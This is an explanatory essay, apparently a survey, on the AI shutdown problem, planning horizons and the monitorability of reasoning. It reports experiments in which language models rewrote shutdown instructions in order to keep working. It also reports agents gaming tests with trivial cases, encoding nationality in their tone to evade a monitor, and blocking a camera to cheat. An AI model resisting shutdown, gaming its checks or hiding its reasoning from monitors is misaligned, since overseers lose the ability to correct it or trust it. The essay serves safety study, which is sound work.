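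A defender can reply that we know what people want to drink, whereas developers may not know what goals their training has produced. Without that knowledge, the count gives some reason to expect resistance, but a weak one, because training doesn't pick each arrangement with equal probability. A better reason, which doesn't depend on the theorem, is that developers select machines for being useful, and a machine that is off can't do most useful tasks. This selection could make resistance more common than the count implies, or less common if developers also select for accepting shutdown.

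*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* raises two further objections. The first is that the theorem supports a claim about avoiding shutdown, but not the larger claim that AI systems will pursue their goals in catastrophic ways. The second is that feasible technical solutions could remove the threat.

### Uncertainty about the goal

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed a solution in which the machine still maximises utility, but the utility is a person's and the machine doesn't fully know it. The machine can act at once, propose the action and wait for the person's decision, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

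Suppose the machine believes that an action has a probability of 0.8 of being worth 10 to the person and 0.2 of being worth −20. If the person always decides correctly, the options are worth

Act at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

Wait: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The machine waits because the person will veto the action exactly when it would do harm. The veto is worth 4 to the machine, just as a road report would be worth something to a driver. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine never does better by bypassing a person who decides perfectly, and that it does strictly worse if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

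The veto has value only because it depends on what the person wants. If lightning stopped the machine one time in five, regardless of the action's value, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, less than the 4 the machine could expect if it protected itself.

People also make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−20) × e = 8 − 12e

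The machine then defers only if e is below 1/3. The more confident the machine is, the fewer mistakes it will tolerate.

| Machine's probability of harm | Act at once | Wait, person never errs | Wait, person errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 |

With a person who errs 10% of the time, the machine stops deferring once it puts the probability of harm below about 5.3%.

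Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the machine's belief about the action's utility is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π is the probability that the person allows the action, and π′ is how quickly that probability rises with the action's utility. The last factor is the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The machine therefore defers more when it is more uncertain and when the person's decisions track the action's utility more closely.

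A machine is sometimes right not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But not deferring is dangerous when the machine is overconfident. If the machine in the table puts the probability of harm at 1% when it is really 20%, it will act at once and get 4 on average, although waiting would have been worth 6.8. This method may therefore fail when the machine is wrong, which is when an off switch is most needed.

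Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible about its goal, because it would then be less able to tell which actions are worth proposing. The loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from. The model also assumes that the person's decision is the machine's only source of information about the goal. If there were another source, the machine might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

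### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is the old or the new kind. All four combinations are equally likely.

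| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person should allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average result of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Under this best policy, the assistant bypasses the person half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational.

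If the assistant could tell the person which kind of code it had, it could always wait, and the average would be 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, sometimes makes the machine defer less.

In this model, the machine and the person have the same utility function, so bypassing the person is good for the person by definition. This offers little reassurance to designers who want an off switch in case the machine's goal is wrong.

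*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the original result to any beliefs the machine might have and any pattern of human error, and shows that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli and colleagues object that it unrealistically models an irrational person as someone who minimises their own utility. In their version, the machine learns the person's utility from stated preferences, and the person is rational within cognitive limits. They prove that the machine can stay under such a person's supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about that utility, which a standard neural network that outputs a single estimate does not do.

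### Having no preference about when to stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley would change the machine's preferences instead. As Benavoli and colleagues summarise his theorems, an agent that prefers its shutdown button pressed or unpressed will try to cause or prevent the pressing accordingly. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have such a preference.

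Thornley proposes giving up completeness, the requirement that an agent can compare any two options. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) states his condition that the agent prefers one possible history to another only if both have the same length. Suppose a delivery vehicle could shut down at noon or at six. It prefers three deliveries by noon to two, but has no preference between three by noon and eight by six. If it were indifferent between them, a ninth delivery by six would make it prefer the later shutdown, but it still has no preference. The vehicle therefore has no reason to give up a delivery in order to work for longer.

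Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to meet this condition in 2026, according to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Their agents collect coins on a grid and can press buttons that make the game last longer. To encourage an agent to vary the length of its games, the reward for coins falls if it keeps choosing the same length. The researchers measured neutrality, which is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each length, and usefulness, which compares the coins it collects with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. For example, if an agent splits its games evenly between two lengths and collects 2 of 2 coins in short games and 4 of 5 in long ones, it is 90% useful.

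An agent with the highest Neutrality score can still resist shutdown. When games have two possible lengths, a perfectly neutral agent extends half of them. A defender can reply that resisting shutdown in the real world usually takes effort, which a neutral agent has no reason to make. But when resistance takes no effort, whether the agent resists is a matter of chance. The agent also has no particular reason to keep its off switch working, so it might break the switch as a side effect of its task. Because its preferences are incomplete, it can also be money-pumped unless it keeps track of the options it has turned down.

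### Putting shutdown first

Benavoli and colleagues give a different reason for allowing incomplete preferences. They argue that a machine defers less to people who seem to make mistakes, and that people look irrational when forced to choose between answers they cannot compare.

One proposal for shutdown drops continuity, the axiom that rules out infinitely large differences in value. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 100 for obeying a shutdown instruction. The machine will still disobey if it expects to gain more than 100 by finishing its task. A larger bonus raises this threshold but doesn't remove it. If the bonus were instead for being off, whether or not the machine had been told to shut down, it might switch itself off to collect the bonus.

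In Benavoli and colleagues' solution, the value of being off depends on what the person has said, and obeying takes absolute priority over everything else. The machine considers the task only if its options tie on obedience. The researchers concede that this rule would be hard for a machine to learn from examples of people's preferences.

Giving shutdown instructions absolute priority over other goals works well when it is certain which actions obey them, but badly when small probabilities are involved. Suppose a delivery vehicle could spend all day testing its radio, which would reduce the chance of missing a shutdown instruction from one in a billion to one in two billion. No number of deliveries could outweigh that reduction, so the vehicle would never leave the depot. The designers could set it to ignore risks below some level, but choosing that level means trading safety against deliveries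 again.

Making a machine prioritise obedience does not by itself stop it from influencing its instructions. If it persuades its owner not to press the shutdown button, it can finish its task without disobeying any instruction.

### Tests on language models

Language models have resisted shutdown in experiments. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. In a simplified version, a model has three tasks to complete, and during the first it gets a warning that starting the next one will trigger a shutdown. Some models allowed the shutdown. Others, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes rewrote or circumvented the shutdown instruction and kept working. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

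Schlatter and colleagues also told the models to allow the shutdown. Most models were more likely to resist when this instruction was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence, than when it was in the user's message. A machine that gave absolute priority to such instructions would have complied in both cases.

The experiment shows that models can resist shutdown without anyone programming them to. It doesn't show that these models maximise expected utility, because a model that had learned in training to finish what it started might also resist. The experiment compared models and prompts, not decision rules, so it can't show whether a quantilizer built from the same model would resist less. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes how to turn any trajectory, the record of an agent's steps through a task, into a shutdown test. Researchers could use such tests to compare ordinary sampling,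 best-of-N and quantilizing on a single model.

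## How far ahead a system plans, and whether its search can be seen

A program has a reason to resist shutdown only if it takes into account what it could gain afterwards. Its planning horizon, the number of future steps whose results it takes into account, therefore matters for safety under any decision rule. Where it searches also matters. A conventional chess program builds a tree of moves that an engineer can print out and read. A trained neural network may also look ahead, but in its internal calculations, so its developers may not know how far it looks or what it considered.

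### Why a long horizon can make harm worthwhile

Suppose a delivery vehicle earns 2 a day while it keeps to its speed limit. It could instead spend a day disabling its speed limiter, at a loss of 3, and then earn 4 a day. Its utility function omits the danger to other road users. Over n days, obeying the limit is worth 2n and disabling the limiter is worth −3 + 4 × (n − 1).

| Days the program counts | Obey the limit | Disable the limiter |
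|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 20 | 33 |

A program disables the limiter if it plans over four or more days, but not if it plans over fewer. Discounting has a similar effect. If the vehicle works forever, disabling the limiter is worthwhile only when the discount factor is above 5/7, or about 0.71.

The short horizon prevents the harmful step without identifying it as harmful, so it also rules out useful steps whose benefits come later. The same program would not spend a day fitting a roof rack that brought the same initial loss and later gain. A short horizon also fails to prevent harm that brings an immediate gain. If the vehicle had no limiter, the program would speed on the first day.

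### The case against building long-term planners

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues base a proposal for regulation on the dangers of long planning horizons. They argue that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and escape human control, whether or not developers trained them by reinforcement learning. They also argue that tests of a sufficiently capable agent are unlikely to reveal the danger. An agent that expects to gain more after its release has a reason to behave well until then, even if it gains less in the meantime.

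Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory.

One objection to the argument is that its first premise concerns incentives, and, as critics of the power-seeking theorems point out, an incentive is weak evidence of what a particular trained system will do. Another is that its second premise makes the claim hard to check, because a good test result would not count against it. A defender can reply that regulators shouldn't wait for evidence that could arrive only after an irreversible failure. This reply is fair for very capable systems, but it depends heavily on deciding which systems those are.

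A ban also needs a workable definition of long-term planning. A company could build an agent that plans one day at a time but leaves notes for the next day, and the notes might add up to a plan lasting a year. *Position* (2025), also motivated by concern about existential risk, proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. Regulators could observe these actions more easily than a planning horizon, but they would have to let the agent run first.

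### Training with a short horizon

A less drastic approach is to keep the benefits of planning but remove the incentive for harmful first steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a way to train an agent with a horizon of one step that can still pursue long-term aims. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest

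immediate reward + expected later rewards

MONA instead favours the action with the highest

immediate reward + overseer's approval

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer can be a person or another model.

In the delivery example, suppose the overseer plans over ten days. It expects the roof rack to bring in an extra 2 a day for nine days, so it gives the rack an approval of 18. Fitting the rack is then worth −3 + 18 = 15, against 2 for an ordinary day's work. The overseer sees no good reason to disable the limiter and gives no approval for it, so disabling it is worth −3. The vehicle therefore fits the rack and leaves the limiter alone. The overseer need not realise that disabling the limiter is dangerous, as long as it expects no benefit from it. But an overseer that predicted only the vehicle's earnings would approve of both changes.

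Developers apply the method by cutting each recorded episode into single steps, adding the approval to each step's reward, and training on the steps separately. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the true value of continuing optimally, the resulting policy is optimal. If it equals the reward an expert would expect to collect from that point on, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Both proofs concern the measured reward, which may be a poor proxy for what the developers want.

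### What MONA did in tests

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on tasks where an agent can cheat by using an early step to prepare for a later one. In the first two tasks, the agent was a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. The ordinary agent and the MONA agent received the same rewards. The only difference was that in ordinary training, the reward for the second step could also influence the first step.

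In the coding task, each agent wrote ten test cases for a problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they covered very little of the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of good tests.

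In the loan task, the agent summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly and received almost no penalties, because it had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent made about 70% of decisions correctly, which was roughly the best possible without using nationality, and the same change hardly affected its score.

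The third task, Camera Dropbox, is set on a small grid. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the designers expect one box per episode. But the agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first. If the intended solution takes 5 steps and the trick takes 15, they earn 0.95 and 1.85, so an agent that plans far enough ahead will choose the trick.

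In this test, a program that could already do the task properly gave the approval. This made the test easier than a real application, where the overseer's judgement would be imperfect. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but they still found a horizon at which it performed strongly without cheating.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect approval with two simple models trained on examples to predict intended behaviour and cheating. The first two rows below come from data released by the original researchers, and the third is Heath's best result with learned approval.

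| Training | Cheated | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval never cheated, but it usually failed at the task. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. He trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each version once. Longer training might make the agent competent or bring the cheating back.

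### What a short horizon gives up

An agent that can learn only plans its overseer understands will miss some good ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. MONA would probably not have learned it, because nobody would have approved of it in advance. In Go, missing the move would have no benefit, since the rules define winning exactly. But when the reward may be wrong, a baffling plan could be brilliant or harmful, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

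In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues considered this drawback too great for the systems of the time, which were much weaker than today's. They recommended better monitoring for those systems and proposed MONA for future ones whose cheating people could no longer detect.

Trying to improve the overseer's approval by letting it see how things turn out can undo the protection. In one version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and the approval depended on the result. The agent learned to slant its summaries so that the copy would decide by nationality.

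The method also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the coding task, an agent could write a program that just listed the expected answers to the tests. So developers have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge, and nobody knows how small that would be for a very capable agent. In comments on a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, one reader worried that the agent would learn actions that impress the overseer but don't work. The reply was that the overseer would notice a wrong click once it saw the next screen, so a computer-using agent might be inefficient but not useless. This is plausible for booking a restaurant, where mistakes show up quickly, but less so for a research project.

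Richard Ngo's *Arguments Against Myopic Training* (2020) raises a deeper objection. Training with a short horizon removes one incentive to plan, but the trained agent may plan anyway. Language models learn to predict one word at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. An agent might similarly acquire goals of its own and take a step that commits its later selves to them, even though training never rewarded this. Farquhar and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out. Researchers have to look inside a trained network to find out how far ahead it plans.

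### Look-ahead inside chess networks

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network alone. It takes one position as input, processes it in a single pass through 15 layers and outputs a probability for each legal move. It plays strongly even without tree search, with a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

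The network is a transformer, the type of network used in most language models. It keeps a set of numbers, called activations, for each square of the board, so Jenner and colleagues could check whether the squares of future moves have a special role. They used 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version of it does not. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4 for checkmate.

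To test a square's importance, the researchers made a small change to the position that altered the network's preferred move. They then copied the activations for the tested square from the altered position into the network's calculation for the original one. In the tenth layer, doing this for the square of White's second move (h4 in the example) reduced the odds of the correct first move by an average equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Of the 61 squares other than this one, the first move's square and the changed square, the most influential produced an average fall equivalent to 50% to 37%.

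They next interfered with attention, the mechanism by which a transformer passes information between squares. They set one of about 1.5 million attention values to zero, which stopped one part of the network from passing information from the second move's square back to the first's. In more than 10% of puzzles, this had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. In another test, they blocked information about where the piece could go after its second move. In the example, this would hide that a rook on h4 gives checkmate. The effect was at least that large in 60% of the puzzles used for this test.

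Finally, the researchers trained a simple program to read White's second move from the activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when they applied the same method to an untrained network. The activations therefore contain this information, and the interventions show that the network uses it.

Jenner and colleagues' evidence concerns a single line of play, and they did not test whether the network compares several lines, as a search would. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it considers several, and that it can process positions up to seven moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately. How it looks ahead varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the interventions on puzzles whose solutions the network seems to have "forgotten", and concludes that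 learned habits can override look-ahead when the network chooses a move.

### Plans in Sokoban and in language models

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse, and a wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network that learned the game from rewards, without a built-in planner. Its activations contain a plan that affects its behaviour and predicts its moves about 50 steps ahead. Through this training, the network also learned to sometimes walk in circles at the start of a level, which gives it time to improve its plan before it touches a box.

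*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later paper by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), describes part of the mechanism. It identifies groups of activations that record which way the network will push a box from each square. The network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and puts negative values at obstacles. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues changed the activations that represented a similar Sokoban network's intended route, and the network took a longer route that it would otherwise have avoided.

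The evidence for language models is thinner. Koyena Pal and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's activations contain some information about the words it will write several places later. As Jenner and colleagues note, this study didn't focus on whether the information affects the model's next word. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested for such an effect in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse ending in "grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. Before the model began the second line, its activations represented "rabbit", the word that would end it. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green".

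These experiments show that networks can learn to plan without anyone designing a planner. They don't show how often networks do so, since the researchers chose cases where planning would help. The same methods also couldn't easily show that a network isn't planning. In chess, the researchers could use the rules and a strong program to find the best future moves, so they knew which squares to examine. Nobody has a similar way to work out what an agent that runs a business might be planning, so a failure to find a plan might only mean that the researchers had looked for the wrong thing. The plans they found cover a few chess moves, one puzzle or one line of verse. Regulators couldn't yet use these methods to decide which systems are long-term planning agents.

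### Reading the search in written reasoning

A language model's written chain of thought makes some of its search visible, and is more likely to record a long search than a short one. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can compute before it writes the next token, so it usually has to write out the intermediate steps of a longer calculation. It can choose a rhyme or find a two-move chess combination without writing anything down.

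A reader may not be able to follow a system's search even when it goes through the text. In the loan task, the monitor had access to everything the agent wrote but still missed the nationality conveyed by its tone. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so that the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality, and it still put the information in the tone. This suggests that the penalty was not what taught the agent to hide the information. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, and the reward for correct decisions taught it to convey the information without doing so. They advise against training with a full horizon alongside a monitor unless the developers can tolerate hidden reasoning of this kind.

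Researchers can also edit a model's written reasoning to test whether the model uses it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the model changed its answer. It often did on some tasks, which suggests that it was using the text, but rarely on others, where the written steps revealed little about how it had reached the answer. The models are old, but the test still works for any system whose reasoning developers can edit.

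A 2025 paper whose authors included several OpenAI researchers called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

New network designs could let a model search for longer without writing out its steps. A looped transformer sends information through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before it writes anything. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes how the technique alarmed safety researchers. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer see any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo,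 who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable. Such a standard would probably be easier to enforce than a limit on how far ahead a model may plan. Developers can plant known misbehaviour and count how often a monitor catches it, but they have no comparable way to measure how far ahead a network plans.
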